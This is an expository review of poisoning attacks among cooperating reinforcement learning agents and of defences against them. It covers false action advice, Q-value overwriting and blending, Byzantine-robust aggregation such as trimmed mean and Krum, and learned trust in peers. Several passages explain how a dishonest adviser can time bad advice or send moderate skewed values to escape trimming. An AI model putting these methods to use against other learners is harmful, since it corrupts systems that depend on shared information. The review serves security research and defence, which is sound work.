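# Advice, experience and network weights shared between reinforcement learning agents as an attack surface

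## Learning agents that share what they know, and the attacker among them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trying actions and collecting rewards. An agent that learns alone needs many trials, so for more than thirty years researchers have let agents help one another. One agent requests a recommended action, an estimate, a record of past steps or a copy of the network weights from another, and learns from what it receives. This usually speeds up training, but the agent cannot check the source, so a dishonest or faulty peer can supply false information. Researchers call this poisoning, which means corrupting the information a system learns from so that it learns something worse or something the attacker chose.

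### A robot in a grid

Reinforcement learning is usually taught with the example of a robot on a grid of squares. In the version in Lei, Ye and colleagues' (2023) survey of the field's security problems, the robot has to reach an object, some squares hold obstacles, and each turn the robot can move up, down, left or right. The state is the robot's situation, here the square it stands on, and the action is the move it picks. After each move the environment returns a number called the reward, which is higher when the robot gets nearer its goal and lower when an obstacle is in the way. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and the agent's task is to find the policy that collects the most reward over time.

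The agent multiplies a reward by a discount factor, written γ and usually a little below 1, once for every step it has to wait for that reward. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 from one step away and 0.81 from two. The Q-value of an action in a state is the agent's estimate of the total discounted reward that follows from taking that action there. An agent with accurate Q-values only has to pick the action with the highest one.

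Q-learning is a simple and much-used way to get them. The agent keeps a table with one Q-value for each pair of state and action, and after every move it corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state, a the action, r the reward and s′ the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate η sets how far the old value moves towards the learning target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′). The agent observes the reward r, but the second term is its own guess about what comes next.

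A small run in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, makes this concrete. Three cells stand in a column, the discount factor is 0.9, and moving down from the third cell ends the episode with a reward of 1. Every Q-value starts at 0, and each new target simply replaces the old value (η = 1). The Q-values for moving down then develop like this:

| After episode | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
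|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The reward affects the value estimates one cell further back each episode, and a false value spreads the same way. Suppose that in the second episode the agent asks a peer for the value of cell 3, and the peer answers 5 instead of 1. The entry for cell 2 becomes 4.5, and in the third episode the entry for cell 1 becomes 4.05, although the environment never gives a reward above 1. If the peer lies only once, correct values overwrite the false ones one episode later.

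A falsely low value can last longer. The agent prefers actions with high Q-values, so it may stop trying the good action and never gather the evidence that would correct the entry.

### Why agents share, and what they send

An agent learning alone learns slowly because it must try each action in each state many times. Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that the table of action values converges to the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state forever. They added that no method could guarantee the best policy under weaker conditions in an environment with randomness. Real agents stop far sooner, but a ten-by-ten grid with four moves still has 400 entries that each need repeated visits. Lei (2024), in *A Study on Learning Knowledge-based Security in Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis on agents that advise one another, adds that agents often have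 few chances to interact with their environment.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tan, 1993) provided early evidence that agents learn faster when they exchange policies or episodes, though this requires communication. In the experiments, hunters in a grid world learned to catch randomly moving prey. Two hunters could use one common policy, average their policies every 10, 50 or 200 steps, or give each other records of successful hunts to replay. With any of these methods, they learned faster than two hunters learning separately, and records from an expert hunter helped most. Tan reports, however, that the separate learners eventually reached the same level. When hunters could see only a short distance and shared what they saw, the extra information slowed training, even though it was accurate.

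Later work gave agents fixed roles as helper or learner. *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the best-known scheme, the teacher-student framework of Torrey and Taylor, in which a teacher can suggest actions to a novice so that the novice needs less exploration. The terms here are adviser and advisee, because the adviser need not be an expert. Lei is most concerned with the setting where all agents learn at the same time, and each acts as adviser at some times and advisee at others. Honest advice is often wrong in this setting, which makes dishonest advice harder to detect.

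Lei lists the things agents send one another, and they fall into four channels:

- With action advice, the adviser recommends one action for the advisee's current state. This touches the advisee's choice of what to try next, and through it the experience it gathers, while the reward still comes from the environment.
- With Q-value advice, the adviser sends its Q-value for one action, or its Q-values for all actions, in a state the advisee names. The numbers can enter the learning target, in the half that was a guess to begin with.
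- An experience tuple is one recorded step: state, action, reward and next state. The advisee runs its update on the record as if it had taken the step itself, so the sender supplies the reward too.
- Parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside the neural network that replaces the table when there are too many states to list. The receiver adopts them or averages them with its own, which can change its estimates in every state at once.

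Shared advice, experience and weights differ in how much the environment can still correct. *Explainable Action Advising for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats action advice as guidance for exploration that works with any learning algorithm the advisee runs. Bad advice leads to a bad move, but the advisee then sees the true result of that move. The advice budget, a cap on the number of requests, also limits how often this can happen. A false experience tuple isn't corrected this way, because the receiver learns from the recorded result without taking the action. An attacker can exploit this because Q-learning can use tuples from any source, including old logs and other policies, and its update rule doesn't check whether the step took place. Weights are even harder to inspect, since a single number in a network has no meaning that a receiver could compare with its own experience.

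### The attacker

The attacker considered here is an insider, meaning either a member of the group or someone who controls the messages that a member appears to send. The receiver may be unable to tell a dishonest agent from one that has broken down, or from an honest agent on a corrupted link. Computer scientists call any of these a Byzantine agent, which is a group member that may send anything, through malice or fault. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) lists crashes, faulty hardware and unreliable communication channels among the causes.

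Most research on attacks against reinforcement learning has studied outsiders rather than attackers among the learning agents. Lei and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, where an outsider might make the car perceive a nonexistent vehicle at its front right, change a reward of +1 to −1, or make the car turn right when it should go straight. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sort such attacks by five targets: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies. Their list has no separate category for messages between agents.

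An outsider who tampers with rewards changes r in the update formula, and one who tampers with observations changes s or s′. Both need access to sensors or to the signal that carries the reward. Lei considers this unrealistic in many multi-agent systems, such as smart homes, where signals travel such short distances that there is little chance to alter them on the way. This argument deserves some skepticism, because Lei is presenting an insider attack and getting a malicious agent admitted to a group also takes effort. Once inside, though, the attacker needs no further access, because the other agents ask for its input.

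Some insiders attack without sending a false message. Lei describes work on two-agent systems in which the attacker controls one agent's behaviour, and the other agent learns badly because its partner is part of its environment. This attack works through the environment, so it is outside the scope of this report.

How much the attacker knows varies widely between studies. Lei's insider needs only what it has learned itself, the advice it has received from others, and the advisee's state, which any request for advice must contain. Designers of defences usually assume the attacker knows far more. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, assume that attackers can collude and know the whole system, including the other participants' messages and the formula that combines them. Both choices are sensible, because a defence that withstands a fully informed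 attacker also withstands a less informed one, while an attack that requires little knowledge is the greater concern in practice.

The attacker may want to cause general damage, so that the victims learn slowly or settle on a poor policy, or to plant a chosen behaviour. Lei describes outsider attacks of the second kind, in which Rakhsha and colleagues, and later Liu and Lai, steer the victim towards a policy picked in advance. The aim also affects detection, because general damage shows up as lost reward, whereas an agent with one planted habit may score well on every ordinary test.

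The last part of the threat model is the share of the group that the attacker controls, written either as a number, f malicious agents out of n, or as a fraction α. For a class of well-behaved learning problems, Yin and colleagues proved that no algorithm can reduce the error below a lower bound, one part of which grows in proportion to α. A good defence therefore keeps the damage near that bound but cannot eliminate it.

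### Combining several messages

An advisee with several advisers has to combine their messages into one, using a formula called an aggregation rule. The best-studied rules come from distributed machine learning, where many computers train a single model by proposing corrections to its parameters. These rules work equally well on any list of numbers, including Q-values.

The obvious way to combine the values that agents share is to average them. Suppose five agents report the value of the same action in the same state. Four are honest and send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 1.0. The fifth sends −9, which lowers the mean to −1, so an action that was worth taking now looks harmful.

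To make the mean −1, the attacker multiplies −1 by five and subtracts the honest total of 4.0, which gives −9. Blanchard and colleagues proved more generally that a single Byzantine participant can force any result under any rule that adds up the messages with fixed non-zero weights. The attacker needs to know what the others sent, or at least their sum, to force an exact result, but it can do damage without that knowledge by sending a large number.

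To compute the trimmed mean as Yin and colleagues define it, the receiver picks a fraction β below one half, removes that fraction of the values from the top and the same fraction from the bottom, and averages the rest. For vectors, such as a list of Q-values or a network's weights, it does this separately for each coordinate. In the example, β is one fifth, so the receiver drops −9 and 1.1 and averages 1.0, 0.9 and 1.0, which gives about 0.97.

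*Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) gives a short counting argument for why trimming works. If the receiver removes at least as many values from each end as there are attackers, it removes every false value that is larger or smaller than all the honest ones. Any false value that survives must therefore lie between the smallest and largest honest values. In the example, the fifth agent can send any value from minus a million to plus a million, and the result stays between about 0.97 and 1.03.

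Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues introduced, selects one message instead of averaging. If the receiver has n messages and f agents are malicious, Krum scores each message by summing its squared distances to the n − f − 2 messages nearest to it, then selects the message with the lowest score. It uses only near neighbours because, as Blanchard and colleagues showed, two colluding attackers can defeat a rule that picks the message closest to all the others. One sends a very distant vector, which moves the centre of the whole set away from the honest messages, and the other places its own vector exactly at the new centre. The proof for Krum needs n to be larger than 2f + 2, so the receiver must have at least 2f + 3 messages.

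For one attacker that minimum is five, which the example just meets. Each message gets a score from its two nearest neighbours. The two messages of 1.0 score 0.01 each, 1.1 and 0.9 score 0.02 each, and −9 scores about 198. Krum returns 1.0 because it has the lowest score.

Because Krum returns a single message, its result can be further from the honest average when honest agents disagree more. Suppose the four honest values are 0, 2, 0.5 and 1.5, still with an average of 1.0, and the fifth agent sends −9 again. The two middle values now tie for the lowest score, so Krum returns either 0.5 or 1.5. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, report that practitioners prefer MultiKrum, an extension that averages several of the best-scored messages. Averaging the best four here gives exactly 1.0. They also gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, which holds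 whenever n exceeds 2f and uses a score that counts one more neighbour than the original. By robust they mean that the worst-case error is bounded relative to the honest agents' spread, and they showed that no rule can achieve this unless honest agents outnumber malicious ones.

A constructed example in the same paper shows that MultiKrum also has a weakness. Three honest agents send 0, a fourth honest agent sends −1, and the attacker sends a value just under +1. Because the attacker's value is slightly closer to 0 than the fourth agent's is, MultiKrum drops the honest −1 and keeps the attacker's value. It returns nearly 0.25, while the honest average is −0.25.

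That case points to the assumption behind all these defences. Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest messages are independent estimates of the same quantity, scattered around the truth. The messages of agents still in training, each with its own history and half-formed policy, may scatter much more widely and for reasons other than chance. When the honest values are 0, 2, 0.5 and 1.5, the fifth agent can move the trimmed mean anywhere between 0.67 and 1.33, a range ten times as wide as when the honest agents nearly agreed. An advisee with a single adviser has nothing to trim or compare, since an attacker in that position controls every message it receives.

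An attacker also gains little from sending extreme values once the receiver trims them, so it does better to send values within the honest range that are skewed in one direction. Yin and colleagues had already warned that moderate false values are hard to detect and can still do significant harm, and the advice-poisoning attack in Lei's thesis applies this strategy to Q-values.

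## Action recommendations from a peer

A recommended action, one move for one state, is the shortest message an adviser can send. The advisee makes that move instead of its own and learns from the result. The two agents can represent the state differently as long as they share a set of actions.

Advising schemes differ in who starts the exchange. In Clouse (1996), the learner asked for advice when it was uncertain. Torrey and Taylor (2013) had the adviser watch the learner and step in. Amir and colleagues (2016) required both sides to agree, so the adviser didn't have to watch all the time. *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2019) adopted the same arrangement for groups. The choice affects security as well as efficiency, because an adviser that watches can pick when to give a false recommendation, while one that waits for requests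 can only decide whether to answer.

### Advice on a budget

Taylor, Carboni and colleagues (2014), in *Reinforcement Learning Agents Providing Advice in Complex Video Games*, set out Torrey and Taylor's framework in full. The adviser has already learned the task and follows a fixed policy. It sees each state the advisee enters, but it has an advice budget, which stands for limited communication and, since the framework might one day serve human learners, limited patience. Taylor and colleagues compare five rules for spending it:

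- Early advising uses the whole budget in the first states the advisee meets.
- Alternate advising gives a recommendation every few steps until the budget runs out.
- Importance advising saves the budget for states where the choice matters. The adviser computes I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a) from its own Q-values and advises only if I(s) reaches a threshold.
- Mistake correcting adds a condition: the advisee announces its intended move, and the adviser responds only if it would have chosen differently.
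- Predictive advising does the same without the announcement, because the adviser trains a classifier to guess the advisee's move.

Small advice budgets had a large effect. In Pac-Man, the adviser could give up to 1,000 recommendations, about half the steps of one well-played game, while agents learning alone needed 400 to 800 games. When adviser and advisee were of the same type, importance advising was slightly but consistently better than early advising, and mistake correcting was better still.

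An attacker could use the importance formula just as effectively. I(s) estimates how much the advisee loses by taking the worst action instead of the best one. A dishonest adviser with accurate Q-values can therefore wait for the states where I(s) is highest and recommend the action with the lowest Q-value.

### Advisers that are still learning

A group that starts from nothing has no expert. da Silva, Glatt and Costa (2017), in *Simultaneously Learning and Advising in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a scheme for this case, AdhocTD, in which any agent can advise any other and each has one budget for asking and another for giving. An agent broadcasts a request with a probability that falls as it gets to know the state. With the constants from their experiments, and v for the number of times the agent has visited the state, the probability is

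P(ask) = 1.5^(−√v)

So the agent always asks in a new state, asks 44% of the time after four visits, and 13% after 25. An agent that receives the request answers with probability

P(give) = 1 − 2.5^(−√v · I(s))

where v and I(s) now come from the adviser's own visits and Q-values. An adviser that has visited the state 25 times, and whose Q-values there span 0.2, answers 60% of requests. If several agents answer, the advisee takes a majority vote.

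da Silva and colleagues tested this in simulated soccer, with three learners attacking a goal that a skilled goalkeeper defended. From about episode 1,400 until the end at 5,000, learners using AdhocTD scored significantly more often than learners without advice, and they spent less than 40% of the budget. Torrey and Taylor's importance rule made learners significantly worse than no advice between roughly episodes 100 and 750, because half-trained Q-values are a poor guide to which states matter. Making one of the three agents an expert did not cure this, since the two novices went on giving misleading advice. Honest agents did all of this damage.

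Both probabilities in AdhocTD depend on advisers reporting their confidence truthfully. Early in training, honest agents have visited few states and seldom answer, but a dishonest agent can answer every request, so it will often cast the only vote. Da Silva and colleagues designed the scheme for cooperative agents and left trust among self-interested agents to later work.

Visit counts stop being useful when nearly every state is new, as with camera images. In 2019, İlhan and colleagues replaced them with a pair of neural networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to reproduce its output on the states the agent has learned from. A large gap between the two outputs marks an unfamiliar state, where the agent should ask for advice. They kept the majority vote and broke ties at random, so in their groups of three, if an agent's two peers disagree and one is dishonest, the agent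 has an even chance of following the dishonest one.

*Learning to Teach in Cooperative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Omidshafiei, Kim and colleagues, 2018) replaces hand-written rules with learned policies. In its algorithm, LeCTR, each agent learns one policy for the task, one for when to ask for advice, and one for when and what to advise. Training alternates between learning the task from scratch with the current advising policies and improving those policies using a reward that measures how much the advisee learned.

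When Omidshafiei and colleagues gave advisers the task reward that followed from their advice, the advisers learned to recommend the best action every time, and the advisees performed badly once they had to act alone. The reward that worked best was 1 if the advisee's own value estimate exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise. The table gives the final performance of two agents that had to reach opposite goals in a 17-cell hallway and in a 17-by-5 room.

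| Scheme | Hallway | Room |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Early advising | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Importance advising | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| AdhocTD | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| LeCTR | 0.77 | 0.68 |

Early advising scored zero even with expert advisers. An agent that constantly follows advice doesn't explore, and correct advice can't make up for the lack of exploration.

LeCTR would also be easier for a dishonest adviser to exploit. The adviser receives the advisee's state and its Q-values for all actions, so it can tell when the advisee is undecided and advice would be enough to change its action. The advising policies train together on a joint reward, which assumes that every agent wants the group to learn. With only two agents, there are also no other advisers to outvote a dishonest one.

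### What a false recommendation does

In the three-cell column from the Q-learning example, moving down from cell 3 earns 1, and the correct values for moving down are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. If a dishonest adviser tells an agent in cell 3 to move up, the agent lands in cell 2, earns nothing, and sets the value of moving up from cell 3 to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is correct. The advice delays the agent by two steps, but the agent correctly learns that moving up from cell 3 is worse than moving down.

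Q-learning recovers in this way because it is off-policy, meaning its learning target uses the best action in the next state regardless of what the agent does there. Watkins and Dayan's convergence guarantee therefore still holds under bad advice, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

Da Silva and colleagues used Sarsa in their experiments, as did Taylor and colleagues in most of theirs. Sarsa is less resilient to false advice because its target uses the action the agent actually takes next. If the agent moves down from cell 2 to cell 3 and the adviser then sends it up, Sarsa's target for the move from cell 2 is 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73, instead of 0.9. The false advice makes a good move look worse than it is, and the error remains until the agent passes through again without following the adviser.

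The budget can limit corrupted steps to a small share of training. İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2021), in *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, allowed 10,000 recommendations in a training run of 3 million steps, or about 0.3%. That share probably understates an attacker's influence, because early experience shapes a neural network more than later experience. Their agents learned from a memory of past steps that started at 50,000 entries, and early advising supplied a fifth of them.

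### When the environment does not correct the advice

Limiting the number of recommendations gives the advisee weaker protection if it learns to imitate them. İlhan and colleagues trained a separate network on the 10,000 recommendations so that the advisee could reuse them in similar states. The advisee followed the imitated advice in about 67,000 further steps in the racing game Enduro, 73,000 in Pong and 105,000 in Freeway, a game about crossing a road. These made up between 21% and 32% of all its exploratory steps. With an honest adviser, reuse helped most in Pong, where the final score was 13.4 with reuse, 6.7 with advice alone and −2.8 without advice. Reuse would also multiply a dishonest adviser's recommendations seven- to tenfold, without the adviser having to send any more.

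İlhan and colleagues limit reuse in two ways, for reasons unrelated to attacks. The advisee reuses advice in only about half the episodes, and only on steps where it would have explored anyway, because overriding its own choices too often would leave wrong Q-values uncorrected. Reuse is still an active research topic. *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (2026) tests advisers that are right 100% or 90% of the time, so its results provide little evidence about advisers that are deliberately wrong.

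Sparse rewards cause a different problem. When only reaching the goal is rewarded, every earlier move earns zero, so the agent can't tell good moves from bad ones until it has reached the goal at least once and the goal's value has spread back to earlier states. Until then, an adversary can keep the agent away from the goal. For example, if an agent in a corridor steps towards the goal half the time and follows an adversary away from it the other half, it makes no progress on average.

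The true reward may also arrive too late to prevent damage. The convergence guarantee requires an agent to keep returning to every state. A simulated agent can do this because it starts a new episode after a fatal move, but a physical robot that has driven off a ledge does not start over.

Too little exploration can leave an advisee stuck with a bad habit. Taylor and colleagues saw this in a small StarCraft battle, in which a soldier loses 0.3 points per step, up to 300 in an episode. The best policy is to shoot the enemy from behind a barrier, which scores about 20. When a poorly trained adviser gave 50 recommendations, the advisees ended up running at the enemy to die quickly, which scores about −15. Because that is far better than wandering about for −300, ordinary learning reinforced it, and the good policy became much harder to find. The advisees received the true rewards throughout,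 but they explored on only 5% of their steps. Most of the advising rules still beat learning alone on average score, so the harm would not have shown up in a test based only on that score.

All this assumes that the advisee only acts on the advice. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which a harmless-looking tip, to go up whenever on a ladder, was written directly into the Q-values. The agent began climbing down so that it could climb up again and collect the inflated value.

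In *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, Mesto and Cruz (2025) come close to testing how much bad advice a learner can take before the adviser becomes useless. Their advisers recommend the best action with a set probability and otherwise the worst one, on a grid where the goal moves every ten episodes. The learner consults the adviser trained for the current goal, and "availability" is the chance that this adviser responds.

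| Availability and accuracy | Average reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No advisers | −15.8 | 18% |
| 0.2 and 0.2 | −14.9 | 18% |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.5 | 52% |
| 1.0 and 1.0 | 9.2 | 85% |

Mesto and Cruz put the threshold at about 0.6 for both the accuracy and the availability of advice, and found that accuracy mattered more. Below the threshold, advisees did no better than agents learning alone. The experiment can't show much about whether bad advice makes agents perform worse than they would alone, because agents learning alone reached the goal so rarely that their performance had little room to fall. An attacker who chose when to give bad advice would also do more damage than one whose errors were random.

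### Bad advice with a normal immediate reward

Cheng and Li (2021), in *Poisoning Attack for Inter-agent Transfer Learning*, treated false action advice as an optimisation problem. They studied the case of one adviser and one advisee. Derstroff, Cerrato and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Learning*, who built a defence against the attack, describe the attacker's objective as minimising the advisee's long-term reward, under the constraint that the immediate reward stays the same. For a single state s with best action a*, one can write this as

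minimise Q(s, a) over the actions a, subject to r(s, a) = r(s, a*)

The constraint hides the attack from an advisee that judges each recommendation by the reward it brings. In Pac-Man, where a food pellet is worth 10 points, the attacker couldn't send the player down an empty corridor when a pellet was within reach, but it could choose the pellet that leads towards a ghost. In a grid where only the goal gives a reward, the constraint rules out almost nothing, since all moves that don't reach the goal score the same.

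Cheng and Li report that the attacker could significantly influence the advisee's performance under all three query models they examined. They conclude that designers of advising schemes must consider whether the adviser is reliable, which most earlier work had assumed.

### Learning which peers to trust

Derstroff and colleagues let each agent learn for itself whose advice to follow. Several agents learn the same task from scratch, each in its own copy of the environment. There is no advice budget, and at every step an agent asks all its peers what they would do, adds its own preferred action to the list, and picks one.

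They treat this choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and has to divide the plays between trying machines out and using the best one so far. Here the peers are the machines. The problem is non-stationary, because the peers are learning too and today's worst may be next week's best. Agent i therefore picks peer j's recommendation with a probability proportional to exp(v / τ), where v is its trust in j and the temperature τ sets how much it experiments. After following the advice it updates its trust:

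v ← (1 − α) v + α ω, with ω = r + γ Q(s′, π(s′)) − Q(s, π(s))

Here π is the agent's own policy. ω compares what the advice led to with what the agent expected from its own choice, so the scheme can catch an attacker who leaves the immediate reward unchanged. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, only reaching the goal gives a reward, and the agent is in a state with value 0.81. A step towards the goal leads to a state with value 0.9, so ω = 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0. A step away leads to a state with value 0.729, so ω is about −0.15, even though neither step gives a reward.

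If these become the trust values of two peers, the agent follows the bad peer 46% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 4% of the time at 0.05. The method is weak at the start of training, when all the Q-values may be near zero, because both steps then give an ω of about 0.

The full scheme averages this trust value with the agent's Q-value for the recommended action, which doesn't depend on who sent it, and a leaderboard value that pools all agents' experience of each peer. Derstroff and colleagues tested it in a square room where the agent starts in the centre and the goal lies at a random point on the border. Following Cheng and Li's design, one peer always recommended moving away from the goal. The learners came to ignore this peer and still learned faster than agents training alone.

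The trust mechanism made less difference without an adversary. In a 21-by-21 room, agents with the mechanism averaged a reward of 72 over training, agents that picked among the recommendations at random averaged 68, and single agents averaged 46. In a 27-by-27 room, random picking did better than the trust mechanism, averaging 69 to its 58. When all the peers are honest, most of the benefit seems to come from having several recommendations to try, and the trust mechanism is worth using mainly when one of the peers is hostile.

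Weak but honest peers can still be useful. All the learners in these groups began as novices and helped one another learn. In a separate test, two learners shared a group with an expert and a novice that had both stopped learning. The learners relied on the expert, avoided the novice, and moved away from the expert once another agent had overtaken it. The mechanism therefore measures whether following a peer has helped, and doesn't distinguish malice from incompetence. A weak peer keeps its influence as long as following it helps.

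These tests used a simple adversary, and a cleverer one could exploit weaknesses in the method. Derstroff and colleagues set α to 0.99, so each new outcome almost entirely replaces the old trust value, and a peer could regain trust with a few good recommendations just before a critical state. A dishonest agent that contributes to the leaderboard could also submit false records about the others.

Ganapathi Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues (2021) address the milder problem of a mediocre adviser in *Multi-Agent Advisor Q-Learning*. Their examples are the physics models that fire services use to predict how a wildfire spreads, which are inaccurate but better than nothing. Their framework, ADMIRAL, has one algorithm that learns with the help of an adviser's recommendations and another that evaluates how good the adviser is. They prove guarantees about the fixed points of this learning in games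 where agents' interests may conflict, and report that it withstands poor advice in experiments. These results don't carry over to an attacker, who, unlike a wildfire model, can advise well during the evaluation and badly afterwards.

Work from 2025 and 2026 looks more closely at how an agent comes to trust an adviser. In another of Mesto and Cruz's experiments, the advisee always chose the adviser with the highest accumulated reward. It ended up 93% of the time with the adviser trained with the smallest reward for reaching the goal. Mesto and Cruz attribute this to that adviser's small penalty per step, which gives better scores early on, when most attempts fail. The penalty can't fully explain the result, because the advisee rarely chose another adviser that had an even smaller penalty and a larger goal reward. They also point to a feedback loop, in which an adviser that gets ahead early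 is consulted more and so stays ahead. An attacker could exploit this loop by giving good advice at the start. Derstroff and colleagues' random choice among peers guards against such lock-in, at least while the temperature is high.

*Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025) uses Bayesian inference instead. Its agent considers five types of adviser, from one that recommends actions at random to one that almost always picks the best action, and updates the probability of each type after every recommendation. It can also request advice at a penalty, up to a fixed number of times. In a pursuit game called Tag, an agent scored −10.7 without advice and −13.7 when it blindly followed a weak adviser. An agent that inferred the adviser's quality scored −8.0, so it benefited from advice that harmed the blind follower.

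None of the five types is hostile. If an adviser consistently recommended the worst action, the agent could at most conclude that the advice was random and ignore it, although it would do better to avoid the recommended actions. Unlike a beginner, the agent also has a model of the game and computes its Q-values beforehand, so it can check the advice against something reliable.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) does allow for hostile sources, but the advice it studies is experts' preferences between two behaviours. The learner gives each expert a trust value and, if that value is negative, reverses the expert's stated preferences. Because the learner estimates the reward function and the trust values at the same time, its reward estimate could converge to the opposite of the truth, making honest experts appear hostile and hostile ones honest. The trust values separated correctly in the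 experiments, but they are informative only once the learner's reward estimate ranks behaviours in roughly the right order.

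## Q-value advice and how it enters the learner's update

Recommending an action does not change the advisee's Q-values. The advisee still has to learn the action's value, and the advice may run out before it does. Zhu, Leung and colleagues therefore had advisers send the Q-value itself in *A Q-values Sharing Framework for Multiple Independent Q-learners* (2019). They gave the full method in *A Q-values Sharing Framework for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning under Budget Constraint* (2020).

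Zhu and colleagues give an example from their tests in which two predators were learning to catch one prey, and the right move in a certain state was up. With action advice, one predator's Q-value for moving up started to rise only after seven recommendations. With Q-value advice, a single Q-value was enough to make moving up its highest-valued move. The researchers picked this example from one run, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure the usual size of the effect.

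### The partaker-sharer framework

The method is called the partaker-sharer advising framework (PSAF). The partaker is the advisee and the sharer is the adviser, and any agent can take either role.

The budgets and the rule for asking work as in AdhocTD. An agent's request contains the state and the number of times the agent has updated each action's Q-value there. Another agent then looks up its own best action a* in that state, and answers if

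m_adviser(s, a*) × D / (D + 1) > m_advisee(s, a*)

where m counts updates and D is the gap between the adviser's highest and lowest Q-values in the state. If the gap is 1, the adviser must have updated its value more than twice as often as the advisee. If the gap is 0.2, it needs more than six times as many updates, because the choice of action matters less and small errors could reverse it.

The adviser sends the action, its Q-value and the scaled-down count. If several advisers send a value for the same action, the advisee picks one at random or takes the one with the highest count. It replaces its own value with that one, then takes the action that now has the highest value.

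Zhu and colleagues compared PSAF with learning alone, with AdhocTD, and with a hybrid that follows AdhocTD's rules for asking and answering but sends Q-values instead of actions. The hybrid is the most useful comparison because it differs from AdhocTD mainly in what the agents send. The three games were a hunt with four predators, the simulated soccer task that da Silva and colleagues had used, and Spread, in which two agents must cover two landmarks. With unlimited budgets, PSAF and the hybrid both beat AdhocTD in all three games.

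In these experiments, where every agent was honest, the timing of advice mattered most when budgets were small. In soccer, with 150 messages per player, AdhocTD and the hybrid used up their budgets before episode 2,000 of 10,000. Both scored significantly less often than PSAF, which needed only about 125 messages. In Spread, with a budget of 1,500, AdhocTD and the hybrid did significantly worse than agents without advice.

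### Overwriting the advisee's own value

PSAF lets each adviser write directly to one entry in the advisee's table. In the three-cell column from the Q-learning example, the correct values in cell 2 are 0.9 for moving down and about 0.73 for moving up. If a dishonest adviser sends 5 for moving up, the advisee stores the 5 and moves up.

How long the error lasts depends on the learning rate. At a rate of 1, the next update replaces the 5 with 0.73. At 0.1, the rate Zhu and colleagues used, each update removes only a tenth of the difference between the entry and its target. The false value also raises the estimate for cell 1, because moving down from cell 1 leads back to cell 2. That higher estimate raises the target for moving up from cell 2, which slows the correction. If all other entries start out correct and the agent always takes its highest-valued move, it moves up 109 times from cell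 2 before it prefers to move down.

A falsely low value for the good move lasts even longer because the agent rarely tries that move. If the agent has two moves to choose from and explores on 10% of its steps, it tries the rejected one about once in 20 visits to the state, and each try removes a tenth of the remaining error.

Honest peers can't outvote an attacker in PSAF, because the advisee keeps one value for each action that anyone has named. AdhocTD instead takes a majority vote over actions. If three honest advisers send 0.9 for moving down and the attacker sends 5 for moving up, a PSAF advisee stores both values and moves up. If the attacker and an honest adviser name the same action, the advisee picks between their values at random, so it may keep the honest one. Picking the value with the highest reported count would remove that chance, because the attacker can report any count.

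### Blending it with the neighbours' values

An advisee can also move its own Q-value partway towards the Q-values it receives. Tan's hunters did this when they averaged their policies. Later methods gave more weight to experienced peers, or to the agent's own value as the agent gained experience.

The version with the most theory behind it is QD-learning, in which each agent exchanges Q-values with its neighbours in a network. Written for rewards instead of costs, its update is

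Q_i ← Q_i + β Σ (Q_j − Q_i) + α [ r_i + γ max Q_i(s′, a′) − Q_i ]

where the sum runs over the neighbours j. Xie, Mou and Sundaram (2021), in *Towards Resilience for Multi-Agent QD-Learning*, call the first correction the consensus term, which pulls the agents towards agreement, and the second the innovation term, which is ordinary Q-learning. All agents see the same states and actions, but each sees only its own reward, and the group wants the policy with the best average. The agents therefore need one another's values to solve the task at all, whereas in PSAF they only save time.

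Blending reduces the effect of a single false value. With β = 0.1, the false 5 raises the agent's Q-value for going up from 0.73 to 1.16. This still changes the agent's choice, but it goes up only 11 times before recovering, and advice from honest neighbours reduces that number further.

Blending protects the agent much less if the attacker repeats the false value. Suppose an agent's only neighbour always sends 5, while the agent's learning target stays at 1. The entry settles at (5β + α) / (α + β), which is 3 if both rates are 0.1 and 4.64 if α has fallen to 0.01 while β is still 0.1. QD-learning makes α shrink faster than β so that honest agents come to agree despite noisy rewards. If a neighbour keeps lying, the same schedule steadily reduces the environment's influence relative to the neighbour's, and the entry drifts towards 5.

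Xie and colleagues note that QD-learning generally fails with even one adversarial agent. Their resilient version tolerates up to F adversarial agents among each honest agent's neighbours if the network is well enough connected, but the values it learns are only close to the optimum. No algorithm can recover the exact average reward in general, because nobody can tell what rewards the adversarial agents really received. The honest agents still learn the best policy for their own average reward if the values of different actions are far enough apart.

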